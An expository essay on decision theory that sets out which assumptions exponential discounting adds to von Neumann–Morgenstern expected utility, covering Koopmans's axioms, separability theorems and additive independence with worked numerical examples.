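# What exponential discounting assumes beyond von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility

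## What expected utility requires of trajectories, and what a discounted sum adds

Exponential discounting is a way to put a single value on a stretch of time by giving each period a number for how good it is, multiplying that number by the same factor once for each step into the future, and adding up the results. With a factor of 0.9, a good day tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as a good day today, and one the day after tomorrow counts 0.81 times as much. Economists use such sums to model saving and to compare public projects whose costs come early and whose benefits come late. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards, researchers use them to define what the program should maximise.

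The standard theory of choice under risk rests on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It shows that a person whose choices among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Economists routinely combine this theory with discounting, under the name "discounted expected utility", but the theorem supports only the expectation. Computing utility as a sum over periods and giving later periods less weight both require further premises.

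### Lotteries over trajectories

A trajectory is a complete sequence of outcomes over time, finite or infinite, which the chooser treats as one object of preference. If every day is either good (G) or bad (B), then GB is the two-day trajectory of a good day followed by a bad one. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, such as a coin toss that yields GG on heads and BB on tails. Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theory does not restrict what an outcome can be. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) examines what the theory implies when the outcomes are the finite trajectories of an agent that moves from state to state.

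Write L ≽ M when the chooser likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and pL + (1 − p)N for a two-stage lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The four VNM axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both, in which case the chooser is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p the chooser is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
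- Independence: for any third lottery N and any p above zero, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness is stronger than it looks. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that it rules out having no preference at all between two options, which differs from indifference because indifference is a judgement about them. The usual argument for independence considers the lottery's two stages separately. Suppose someone has tossed the first coin but not shown the result. If it landed on N, the choice between L and M makes no difference. If it did not, the chooser faces only L against M, so her preference between them should determine her choice.

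The theorem is that a chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on trajectories such that L ≽ M exactly when the expectation of u (its probability-weighted average) is at least as large under L as under M. This u, her VNM utility, is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant, so 3u + 7 works as well as u, but the square or logarithm of u generally does not.

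The utilities in the theorem can be constructed as break-even probabilities. The best trajectory gets utility 1 and the worst gets utility 0. For any other trajectory, continuity guarantees that there is a probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between having that trajectory for certain and a gamble that gives the best trajectory with probability p and the worst otherwise. The trajectory's utility is p. If she is indifferent between GB and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of GG and BB otherwise, then u(GB) = 0.6. Suppose a lottery yields GB or GG with equal chances. Independence lets her replace GB with the equivalent gamble, so the lottery is as good to her as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 chance of GG with BB otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst trajectories, and the chance of the best is the lottery's expected utility.

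The construction never uses the fact that GB consists of two days, or that the good day comes first. Replacing GB with "a pear" would leave the proof unchanged. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe, the theorem applied to trajectories treats each one as an entirely separate entity and allows any ordering of them. In their running example, an agent can reach the same midpoint by two routes and then continue in two ways. The VNM axioms permit it to prefer one continuation after the first route and the other after the second, in which case it has to remember which route it took in order to choose.

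The fourth VNM axiom, independence, is easy to confute with a different assumption behind discounted sums, independence between periods. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, call the two analogous but fundamentally different. The VNM axiom concerns outcomes that exclude one another, and it requires that the value of what a person gets not depend on what she might have got instead. Independence between periods concerns outcomes that she experiences one after another. In their example, a person is choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight, and under independence between periods it should make no difference whether she ate Italian last night. Paul Samuelson, the economist who introduced the discounted sum in its modern form, saw no reason to expect this. He remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow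 can be expected to affect how he trades wine against milk today. The argument about the unseen coin does not rebut this, because it concerns outcomes that did not happen, and he did drink yesterday's wine.

Applying VNM to whole trajectories does implicitly assume one thing about time, that the chooser is indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. This assumption comes from the choice of objects, not from any of the four axioms. A lottery over trajectories records the probability of each trajectory but not the date on which the chooser learns the result. No VNM utility on trajectories can therefore represent the preference of someone who would pay to hear today, rather than next year, about a result she cannot change. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, argues that a rational chooser should not pay for such news, but he states indifference to its timing as a separate axiom.

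### The discounted sum as one utility among many

The discounted sum assigns to a trajectory x0, x1, x2, ... the utility

U = v(x0) + γv(x1) + γ²v(x2) + ...

Here v is the period utility, which reinforcement learning calls reward, and γ is the discount factor. Both v and γ are the same in every period. Economists often state the discount rate ρ instead, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5 per cent a year gives a factor of about 0.952. The total is finite for any positive γ if there are finitely many periods. If there are infinitely many, a bounded v and a γ below one are enough to make the total finite.

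A chooser who ranks lotteries by the expectation of this sum satisfies the four axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because expectations are real numbers. It satisfies continuity because, whenever the expected utility of M lies between those of L and N, some probability p makes the mixture of L and N worth as much as M. If the expected utilities of L, M and N are 5, 3 and 1, for example, p is 0.5. The ranking satisfies independence because N contributes the same amount to both sides of the comparison, so its contribution cancels.

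That check did not rely on utility being a discounted sum, so it works for any other function of trajectories. An agent can therefore satisfy the axioms even if its utility is not a discounted sum.

Counting free numbers shows how much a discounted sum rules out. With three days, each good or bad, there are eight trajectories. Suppose GGG is the best, with utility 1, and BBB the worst, with utility 0. VNM then leaves six free numbers, the utilities of the other trajectories, which can each take any value between 0 and 1. Additive separability, which makes a trajectory's utility a sum of terms that each depend on only one period, reduces the six to two. Each day now has a weight, the amount a good day adds on that date, and the three weights must sum to 1, so two of them determine the third. A discounted sum leaves one free number, γ, because the weights must be in the proportion 1 : γ : γ².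 With γ = 0.9, they are about 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an additive utility that no discount factor reproduces, because the ratio of each weight to the one before it is 0.4 at the first step and 1.5 at the second.

The gap in how many numbers each assumption leaves free widens quickly with the number of periods. Ten days give 1,024 trajectories. VNM then leaves 1,022 numbers free, additivity leaves nine, and the discounted sum still leaves one.

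Two days are enough to show several ways a utility can depart from the discounted sum. Each row below is a valid VNM utility. In the rows that use a period utility, v(G) = 1 and v(B) = 0.

| Utility | GG | GB | BG | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| At least one good day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Saturating total, 1 − exp(−0.5 × number of good days) | 0.632 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0 |
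| Variable factor, 0.9 after G and 0.6 after B | 1.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum with γ = 1.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Someone could reasonably have any of these preferences. A farmer who needs one dry day to bring in the hay has the utility in the second row, because a second dry day is of no use to him. Under the saturating total, the first good day adds 0.393 and the second adds 0.239. With the variable factor, a bad first day makes the second matter less, so the second day's contribution depends on the first. The sum with γ = 1.1 has the form of a discounted sum but gives later days more weight, as someone who likes to save the best for last might.

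Because the rows use different scales, they can be compared by their break-even probabilities but not by their raw numbers. A chooser with the discounted sum at γ = 0.9 would give up a certain GB for a gamble between GG and BB if the chance of GG exceeded 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent. The threshold is 62 per cent for a chooser with the saturating total and 48 per cent for one with γ = 1.1. The farmer refuses every such gamble that carries any risk of BB. The variable factor gives the same threshold as the discounted sum for a certain GB, but for a certain BG it lowers the threshold from 47 per cent to 32. The five choosers make different choices, and all of them satisfy the VNM axioms.

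The saturating total ranks the four certain trajectories exactly as a plain count of good days would: GG first, GB and BG level, BB last. The two can be told apart only by choices involving gambles, where the plain count gives GB a break-even probability of 50 per cent and the saturating total gives a different one. Economists' standard model uses one function to represent both the chooser's attitude to risk and her wish for smooth consumption over time. Traeger makes the general point that the usual axioms of rational choice do not imply that a single function should represent both, and that the VNM axioms leave room for a richer attitude to risk.

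Any utility on trajectories can be written as a sum over time if each reward may depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues show how. They define the reward for each new step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole. For the farmer, a dry first day earns 1, and a dry second day earns 1 if the first was wet and 0 if it was dry. Additive separability rules out this dependence on earlier steps, so writing a utility as a sum does not show that it is additively separable. When an argument uses a discounted sum, one has to check what each term may depend on. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to the four to obtain rewards that depend only on the latest step. Even then, the discount factor may vary from one kind of step to another,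 with a constant factor as a special case.

### The conditions to check

The conditions that separate a discounted sum from an arbitrary VNM utility, and one that concerns its use over time, can be checked in this order:

1. Additivity under risk: the utility whose expectation ranks lotteries is a sum of terms, each depending on one period only.
2. Memorylessness: putting the same beginning in front of two lotteries never changes which of them the chooser prefers, a condition that together with the VNM axioms makes utility a recursion, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove.
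3. A single factor: one more step into the future multiplies period utility by the same γ, whatever happened in that step and however late it comes.
4. A factor below one: the same period utility counts for less the later it occurs.
5. Time consistency: the plan that the chooser prefers now is still the plan she prefers when the time comes to carry it out.

A discount factor below one can have several sources. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will arrive and the prospect that tastes will change. They reserve "time preference" for a preference for immediate utility over delayed utility as such. A person can therefore have good reason to discount future consequences without having any reason for time preference.

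### Two theories with separate origins

Samuelson published the discounted sum in 1937, in a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". In *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (2021), the historian of economics Amélie Fievet stresses that title and reads the article as an attempt to measure utility, with the theory of choice over time as a by-product. Market behaviour reveals which bundles of goods a person prefers, but not how much more utility one bundle gives than another. Samuelson proposed to infer this from how a person spreads her spending over time.

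In Samuelson's thought experiment, someone receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spends it at a rate x that she may vary. The unspent part earns interest at a rate r, and prices and tastes stay constant. He assumed that she maximises the integral of U(x)e^(−πt) over the period, where π is the rate at which she discounts future utility. (In discrete periods the corresponding discount factor is γ = e^(−π).) At the optimum, the marginal utility of spending at time t must equal a constant times e^((π − r)t). An observer who knows π and r can infer from her spending how marginal utility changes with the level of spending, which gives the shape of U. To find π, Samuelson suggested finding the interest rate at which she would spend at an even pace, because r then equals π.

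The whole method depends on the assumption that she maximises this integral. Samuelson did not defend this assumption and called it "completely arbitrary". He explained that it meant satisfaction at each instant depends only on consumption at that instant, and the person tries to maximise the discounted sum of these satisfactions. He took the discount rate to be constant "for simplicity". As Frederick and colleagues note, he also disavowed any connection between utility in his sense and welfare, so the article does not support the view that people ought to discount in this way.

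Samuelson's 1937 article contains no lotteries. Expected utility has a separate history. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people maximise it, to explain their caution in a game of chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave it axioms in *Theory of Games* in 1944, and added the proof as an appendix to the second edition of 1947. Fievet warns against treating the utilities in the two theories as the same quantity, although both are unique up to scale and origin. Samuelson's function represents the intensity of a person's desires and is inferred from her saving, whereas a VNM utility represents her attitude to risk and is inferred from her gambles. Discounted expected utility uses a single v for both, which may be right for a given person, but neither theory contains an argument for it.

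Economists still adopted Samuelson's formula quickly. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no empirical research had shown it to be true. The formula's standing rose again in 1960, when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms about trajectories that the chooser is certain to get.

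## Deriving a discounted sum from choices without risk

The classical argument for the discounted sum starts from a person's ranking of infinite trajectories, each of which she would get for certain rather than as part of a lottery. It shows that if the ranking has a few properties, some discounted sum reproduces it.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, was the first to derive a discounted sum from choices without risk. He wanted to see whether simple postulates about utility would imply Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer to bring future satisfactions forward. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, he followed von Neumann and Morgenstern's plan, but started from preferences over trajectories rather than lotteries and looked for the conditions under which a discounted sum represents them. The sum was a by-product for him, as it had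 been for Samuelson, but Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call its derivation the most important contribution of Koopmans' paper.

### Koopmans's postulates and the recursion

Koopmans assumed that some utility function U represents the person's ranking of trajectories, and imposed five postulates on it:

1. Continuity: a small change to a trajectory changes its utility only slightly.
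2. Sensitivity: for at least one trajectory, changing the first outcome alone changes the utility.
3. Separability of the present from the future: the ranking of two first outcomes does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on what came first.
4. Stationarity: two trajectories with the same first outcome rank in the same order as their continuations would if they began today.
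5. Extremes: there is a best trajectory and a worst one.

Sensitivity excludes people who care only about the remote future. Someone who judges an infinite life by its long-run average consumption violates it, because no single day affects that average.

These postulates do not yet yield a sum. They yield a recursion,

U(x0, x1, x2, ...) = W(v(x0), U(x1, x2, ...)),

in which W is a function of two numbers, the value of the first outcome and the utility of everything after it. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, give a short proof. Fix some continuation as a reference, and let v(z) be the utility of the trajectory that starts with z and goes on with the reference. If two first outcomes have the same v, the person is indifferent between them in front of the reference, and by separability she is then indifferent between them in front of any other continuation. If two continuations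 have the same U, stationarity and separability make her indifferent between them after any first outcome. The utility of the whole can therefore depend only on v(x0) and on the utility of the rest.

In a discounted sum, W is v(x0) + γU(x1, x2, ...), but W can take many other forms, such as the one given by the variable factor introduced earlier. There, a good day contributes 1 and multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.9, while a bad day contributes 0 and multiplies it by 0.6. We can add a middling day M that contributes 0.3 and multiplies what follows by 0.75, and let both numbers vary smoothly for the grades between these three. The resulting utility meets all five postulates. A better first day is always an improvement, and so is a better continuation.

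Now the person chooses between two middling days, MM, and a bad day followed by a good one, BG. If every later day will be good, the continuation is worth 10, so MM gives 0.3 + 0.75 × (0.3 + 0.75 × 10) = 6.15 and BG gives 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 6. She prefers MM. If every later day will be bad, the continuation is worth 0, so MM gives 0.525 and BG gives 0.6, and she prefers BG. No discounted sum can reproduce this reversal, because in such a sum the later days add the same amount to both options.

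To get the discounted sum, Koopmans added condition 3′a, which requires that the ranking of two trajectories that differ only in their first two periods not depend on their common continuation. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, stress that the recursion yields the discounted sum only with this condition. Anyone who cites Koopmans in support of a discounted sum therefore relies on 3′a, which is easy to miss because the five better-known postulates already include one about separability.

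### A cleaner version of the theorem

Koopmans's analysis had a technical fault in that he never stated exactly which trajectories the person ranks. He speculated about dropping the fifth postulate, whose best and worst trajectories limit how good or bad a period can be, so that the theorem would also cover unbounded period utilities. He did not foresee that his other conditions force v to be bounded anyway, as Bleichrodt and colleagues show.

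Let γ be 0.9 and let v be the amount consumed, which has no upper limit. If consumption grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each period, every period contributes the same amount to the discounted sum, and the total is infinite. A person who ranks all trajectories must put this one above every trajectory with a finite total. The trajectories with finite totals have no highest utility, since she could always consume a little more in the first period, and those with infinite totals have no lowest utility, since she could always consume a little less in some period and still have an infinite total. But Koopmans assumed that the values of U fill an unbroken interval, which cannot be split into a lower part without a top and an upper part without a bottom, so one of the two parts must be empty. Constant trajectories have finite totals, so no trajectory can have an infinite one, which requires v to be bounded.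 The theorem would then exclude ordinary period utilities such as the square root of consumption. Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility have a similar unintended consequence, which Peter Fishburn discovered.

The theorem is meant to derive v and γ, so its conditions cannot mention them. This rules out fixing the problem by having the person rank only trajectories whose discounted sum is finite. Bleichrodt and colleagues found two conditions on preferences that impose the same restriction. Constant-equivalence requires that, for each trajectory, the person likes some constant trajectory equally well. Tail robustness limits the influence of the distant future. If she prefers a trajectory to having some outcome β for ever, she still prefers it after β replaces everything beyond a sufficiently late date, and the same holds when she likes the trajectory less than β for ever. A trajectory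 meets both conditions exactly when its discounted sum is well defined and finite.

With the domain settled, two substantive axioms remain:

- Initial-tradeoff independence: the ranking of two trajectories that differ only in the first two periods does not depend on what happens later. This is Koopmans's 3′a.
- Stationarity: putting the same outcome in front of two trajectories, and so postponing both by one period, leaves their ranking unchanged. Here this holds for every outcome one might put in front, so the axiom includes the separability of the future from the present.

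The theorem applies to a ranking over a set of trajectories that includes every trajectory that eventually becomes constant. Some discounted sum, with a continuous and non-constant v and a γ between 0 and 1, represents the ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive, depends on the first period, is continuous on eventually constant trajectories, and satisfies constant-equivalence, tail robustness and the two axioms. The ranking determines γ uniquely and v up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

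### The proof

The proof first extends separability from the first two periods to all of them. A set of periods is separable if the person's ranking of what happens in those periods, with everything else held fixed, does not depend on what the fixed part is. Initial-tradeoff independence makes periods 0 and 1 separable. By stationarity, adding the same outcome to the front of two sequences, which moves everything else one period later, does not change their ranking. Periods 1 and 2 are therefore also separable, as are 2 and 3, and so on. Stationarity also makes the set of all periods from 1 onwards separable, and likewise the set from each later period onwards.

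These sets overlap, so a theorem by the economist William Gorman (1968) applies. If two separable sets share some periods but neither contains the other, then their union, the part they share and the parts they do not share are all separable too. For example, if {0, 1} and {1, 2} are separable, so is {0, 2}, even though days 0 and 2 are not adjacent. Repeating the argument shows that every set of periods is separable.

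Gorman's theorem requires strict separability, which means that an improvement within a set of periods always improves the whole trajectory. Judging a life by its worst day violates this requirement. By that standard, raising Monday from 2 to 3 improves a life if every other day is at 5, but not if some other day is at 1. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which separability is not strict and Gorman's theorem fails.

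The second step turns separability into addition. Gérard Debreu (1960) and Gorman proved that if every set of periods is separable, at least three periods matter, and preferences are continuous over outcomes without gaps between them, then a sum

V0(x0) + V1(x1) + V2(x2) + ...

represents the ranking. At this stage each period has a function of its own, and the functions need not resemble one another.

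The theorem needs three periods because with only two, separability says too little. It then requires only that a better outcome on either day be better whatever happens on the other. Let s and t be the amounts a person eats on two days, and let her utility be s + t + st². More food on either day is always better, so each day is separable. She is indifferent between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both have utility 1, and between (1, 2) and (3, 1), which both have utility 7. If her utility were a sum f(s) + g(t), these two indifferences would give

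f(0) + g(1) = f(1) + g(0)
f(1) + g(2) = f(3) + g(1).

Adding the equations and cancelling gives f(0) + g(2) = f(3) + g(0), so she would have to be indifferent between (0, 2) and (3, 0). But their utilities are 2 and 3, so she prefers (3, 0). Her preferences violate the Thomsen condition, which one has to assume separately when there are two periods.

A third day lets us measure improvements on the first two days in the same way, by the sacrifice on the third day that would exactly offset each one. Because every pair of days is separable, this sacrifice doesn't depend on what happens on the remaining day. We can then compare and add the sizes of improvements on different days.

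Such matching requires outcomes that can be adjusted finely enough. In *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, Gonzales gives an example in which only two components can be adjusted in this way and separability does not imply the Thomsen condition. The theorem therefore does not apply to a ranking of trajectories whose days are all either good or bad. It also requires days of intermediate quality.

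The last main step is to show that the functions V0, V1, V2, ... are scaled copies of one function. This step relies on such a sum being nearly unique. If two sums represent the same ranking, we can turn one into the other by multiplying all its functions by the same positive number and adding a constant to each, as *The Separability Theorems* (2017) also explains. We can remove the constants by choosing a reference outcome and setting every function to zero there.

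Putting the same outcome in front of every trajectory delays each original outcome by one period, so the sum V1(x0) + V2(x1) + V3(x2) + ... ranks the postponed trajectories. By stationarity, this ranking is the same as the one before the delay, which V0(x0) + V1(x1) + V2(x2) + ... represents. Since both sums represent the same ranking, uniqueness implies that the first is the second multiplied by a single number, γ. Then V1 = γV0, V2 = γV1, V3 = γV2, and so on, with the same γ every time. With v written for V0, the original sum is v(x0) + γv(x1) + γ²v(x2) + ....

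Without stationarity, postponing two options by a day can reverse a person's choice between them, even if her utility is a weighted sum of period utilities. Suppose her weights on days 0, 1 and 2 are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which no discount factor fits, and she can add either 2 units of period utility to day 0 or 4 units to day 1. The first option is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the second 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so she takes the 2 units. If both options come a day later, they are worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so she takes the 4 units.

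The remaining step of the proof is to value the tails. Bleichrodt and colleagues start with eventually constant trajectories and use tail robustness to show that γ must be below one. They then extend the sum to the other trajectories by cutting them off at later and later dates.

The infinite horizon helps because any outcome can always be delayed by another period. Koopmans published a further characterisation in 1972. Wakker (1988), in *Derived strengths of preference relations on coordinates*, points out that it relies mainly on stationarity and needs infinitely many dates, and he gives his own result for finitely many dates.

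### Testing the conditions with present values

Most people would find it hard to say whether their preferences are separable. *Discounted Utility and Present Value* (Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues, 2015) restates the conditions as questions about sums of money, for a finite number of periods. Suppose a person is due to receive an extra 100 euros on day 10. The present value of that payment to her is the extra amount of money today that she would like exactly as well. If her preferences are separable, this amount can depend on the size and date of the payment and on what she already has today and on day 10, but not on what she has on any other day. To test this, one can change her income on day 5 and see whether the present value changes.

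An experimenter can test stationarity by making both dates one day later and asking how much extra money tomorrow would be as good as 100 euros on day 11. If stationarity holds and the subject already has the same amounts on the corresponding days, the answer should be the same as before. With many answers, the experimenter can regress present value on income in the other periods to see whether that income has any effect.

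The questions must be about money that the person spends when she gets it. If she can save or borrow, a payment on day 5 changes what she can consume on all other days, and her answers may reflect interest rates more than her preferences.

### When periods are complements

Separability fails when the value of an outcome depends on the outcomes in neighbouring periods. For example, a person may like pasta and curry equally but dislike eating the same dinner two nights running. Each dinner is worth 1 to her, or 0.4 if it repeats the previous night's. She is choosing dinner for tonight and tomorrow, and the third night's dinner is already fixed.

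| First two dinners | Third dinner is pasta | Third dinner is curry |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta, then curry | 3 | 2.4 |
| Curry, then pasta | 2.4 | 3 |

She wants pasta first if the third dinner is pasta, and curry first if it is curry. This violates initial-tradeoff independence. No v and γ can represent her preference, because in a discounted sum the third dinner adds the same amount to both rows.

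Habit has a similar effect. Suppose a plain dinner is worth 1, a good one 2 and a feast 3, but a person used to fine food loses 2 for each step down from one night's dinner to the next. Tonight's dinner is good, and she can make tomorrow's either good or a feast. If the third dinner is a feast, the three dinners total 7 with a good dinner tomorrow and 8 with a feast, so she chooses the feast. If the third dinner has to be plain, the totals are 3 and 2, so she chooses the good dinner.

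If the outcomes are described more fully, so that "curry after pasta" and "curry after curry" count as different dinners with different values, the period utilities add up but the theorem no longer applies. As Bleichrodt and colleagues emphasise, the results of Debreu and Gorman need outcomes that combine freely across periods, and nobody can have "curry after pasta" on Tuesday if Monday's dinner was curry. It is often better to lengthen the periods. If each period is a month, most of the interaction between dinners happens within a period, where v can reflect it.

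The economist John Hicks made a general objection along these lines in 1965. As Becker and Boyd summarise it, how much a person would give up now for more consumption at a later date should depend on what she plans to consume just before and after that date. They also report that the economists Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey saw no reason to study the additive case except that it is easy to analyse.

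The evidence on actual behaviour is mostly on Hicks's side. Frederick and colleagues reviewed three decades of research and catalogued regularities that are inconsistent with the discounted sum. One is a liking for sequences that improve, even when the discounted total is the same. A γ above one also favours late good days, so this liking does not by itself refute separability, but it does when the same person would rather have a single good outcome early. They do not regard these patterns as mistakes that people want to correct, which makes it harder to defend the sum as what people would choose if they thought more carefully. The paper on present values, published thirteen years later, also concludes that separability usually fails in practice. It mentions habit formation, satiation, addiction and the effects of the order of outcomes, and adds that people have questioned separability as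 a norm as well. Both conclusions concern whether separability holds exactly, and neither gives the size of the error that a discounted sum would cause in a particular application. That error may well be smaller for yearly consumption than for dinners.

Asheim and colleagues object to separability on ethical grounds, in a setting where each period is a generation. They suggest that one might reasonably judge the sequence of well-being levels 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, ... better than 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, ..., without judging 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, ... better than 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, .... In both comparisons, the second generation gains at the expense of the first. In the first comparison, it is still worse off than all later generations, while in the second it becomes the best off of all. Initial-tradeoff independence requires the same judgment in both cases, because the tradeoff between the first two generations is the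 same. The example will not persuade someone who thinks that only the sizes of gains and losses matter, but it gives a planner who cares about how generations fare relative to one another a reason to reject the axiom, even if no generation's well-being affects any other's.

### What a ranking of sure trajectories leaves open

Suppose a person's preferences pass all these tests, so a discounted sum U represents her ranking of sure trajectories. Any strictly increasing function of U, such as its square root if U is never negative, represents the ranking equally well, just as the saturating total ranks sure trajectories the same way as a plain count of good days. This is consistent with the uniqueness of v in the theorem. Every sum over periods that represents her ranking is a rescaled version of U, but a utility function does not have to be a sum to represent a ranking.

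Her VNM utility could therefore be U, its square root or something else. One has to ask her about lotteries to find out which. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to risky prospects and obtained stronger conclusions about the form of the utility function than choices without risk allow.

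## Checking that utility is additive when outcomes are uncertain

Let V be the discounted sum that ranks a person's sure trajectories, and u her VNM utility. Because u has to put those trajectories in the same order as V,

u = φ(V)

for some strictly increasing function φ. Anyone who uses the discounted sum as a VNM utility assumes that φ is a straight line.

The shape of φ determines her attitude to risk in the total V. If φ is a straight line, a sure total of 1 is as good to her as an even chance of 0 or 2. If φ is concave, so that each further unit of V adds less to u than the one before, she prefers the sure total. This preference is separate from caution about money on a single day, which the curvature of v can represent. A person whose v is the square root of what she spends prefers a sure 50 euros today to an even chance of 0 or 100, even if her φ is a straight line.

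Economists call utilities of this form Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences, after Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman's 1974 work. *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom-Mirman preferences in continuous time* (2024) explains that, when there is no risk, the function inside φ determines the trade-offs between periods, while φ adds an attitude to variation in discounted lifetime utility.

### A test with two gambles

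To test whether φ is straight, we can use a fair coin to compare two gambles that have the same odds for each day but different risk to the total. In the all-or-nothing gamble, heads gives GG and tails gives BB. In the mixed gamble, heads gives GB and tails gives BG. Both gambles give an even chance of a good day today and of a good day tomorrow. They differ only in whether the two days turn out the same.

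A discounted sum has to value the gambles equally, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. With γ = 0.9, today contributes 0.5 and tomorrow 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in either case, so both gambles are worth 0.95. If φ is the square root, the all-or-nothing gamble is worth half of √1.9, or 0.689, and the mixed gamble is worth the average of √1 and √0.9, or 0.974. The chooser now prefers the mixed gamble, although she ranks GG, GB, BG and BB in the same order as before.

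Peter Fishburn proposed defining independence as indifference between such gambles in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). He was thinking of the many procedures that rate people or products by adding scores on separate criteria, often without stating that this requires the criteria to be independent. His condition, now called additive independence, applies to every pair of outcomes for each day, not just G and B. For two days, it requires that for any x and x′ today and any y and y′ tomorrow, an even gamble between (x, y) and (x′, y′) be exactly as good as one between (x, y′) and (x′, y).

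The five utilities from the opening comparison give these results:

| Utility | All-or-nothing gamble | Mixed gamble | Chance of GG needed to match the mixed gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| At least one good day | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Saturating total | 0.316 | 0.393 | 62% |
| Variable factor | 0.95 | 0.8 | 42% |
| Sum with γ = 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |

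To make the rows comparable, the last column gives the chance of GG, with BB otherwise, that would be as good as the mixed gamble. This chance is 50 per cent for any additive utility and 71 per cent for the square root. For the farmer who needs one dry day, it is 100 per cent, because the mixed gamble already guarantees him that day. The variable factor also fails, but its chance is below 50 per cent, because a good first day makes a good second day count for more. The sum with γ = 1.1 passes because additivity doesn't require later days to count for less.

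### From indifference to a sum

For two periods, the proof that additive independence yields a sum takes a few lines. Choose a reference outcome for each day, r for today and s for tomorrow, and set u(r, s) = 0, as the VNM theorem allows. For any x and y, the chooser is indifferent between an even gamble on (x, y) and (r, s) and an even gamble on (x, s) and (r, y). Equal expected utilities mean that

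½u(x, y) + ½u(r, s) = ½u(x, s) + ½u(r, y).

Since u(r, s) = 0, multiplying by two gives

u(x, y) = u(x, s) + u(r, y).

Since u(x, s) depends only on x and u(r, y) depends only on y, we can call them f(x) and g(y), so u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y). Conversely, any utility of this form passes every such test, because both gambles have expected utility ½[f(x) + f(x′) + g(y) + g(y′)].

This argument assumes much less about the outcomes than the riskless derivation did, because it uses probabilities where that derivation used finely adjustable outcomes. It needs neither a third period nor outcomes of intermediate quality, so it applies even to two days that can each only be good or bad. A person who passes the test also has separable preferences over sure trajectories, so Koopmans's condition 3′a doesn't need to be checked separately.

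For more days, we can treat today as x and the rest of the trajectory as y, split off f(x), and repeat with the next day. In practice it is enough to vary two days at a time while holding the others fixed, as long as the indifference holds whatever values the other days take. With an infinite horizon, some remainder is left after any finite number of steps, and the indifference between gambles doesn't force it to shrink. For example, the long-run average of daily utility passes every two-day test, since changing two days doesn't affect it, but it is not a sum of daily contributions. To exclude it, we also need a condition on the distant future, such as tail robustness.

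Additivity also straightens φ if the quality of a day can vary continuously. Set v to zero at the reference outcome, and let today contribute a to the discounted sum and tomorrow b. Additive independence then requires

φ(a + b) − φ(a) = φ(b) − φ(0).

Raising the total by b must add the same amount to u whether the total starts at a or at zero. An increasing function with this property for all a and b is a straight line.

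If each day can only be good or bad, φ may be nonlinear. Suppose a good day adds 1 to u if it is today and 0.6 if it is tomorrow. This u is additive and ranks the four sure trajectories in the same order as a V with γ = 0.9, so it is an increasing but nonlinear function of that V. Taking the discount factor from preferences over gambles, which give 0.6, removes the nonlinearity. The sure trajectories alone can't identify the discount factor, because 0.6 and 0.9 rank them in the same order.

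### Correlation aversion

A person who prefers the mixed gamble is correlation averse. According to Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, the term comes from Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny, who used it in 1980, while Scott Richard had studied the same property in 1975 as "multivariate risk aversion". She prefers the mixed gamble when

u(GB) + u(BG) > u(GG) + u(BB),

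which we can rearrange as

u(BG) − u(BB) > u(GG) − u(GB).

The left side is what a good second day adds after a bad first day, and the right side is what it adds after a good one. Correlation aversion therefore means good days partly substitute for each other. For outcomes that vary smoothly, Richard's version of the condition is that the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is zero or negative.

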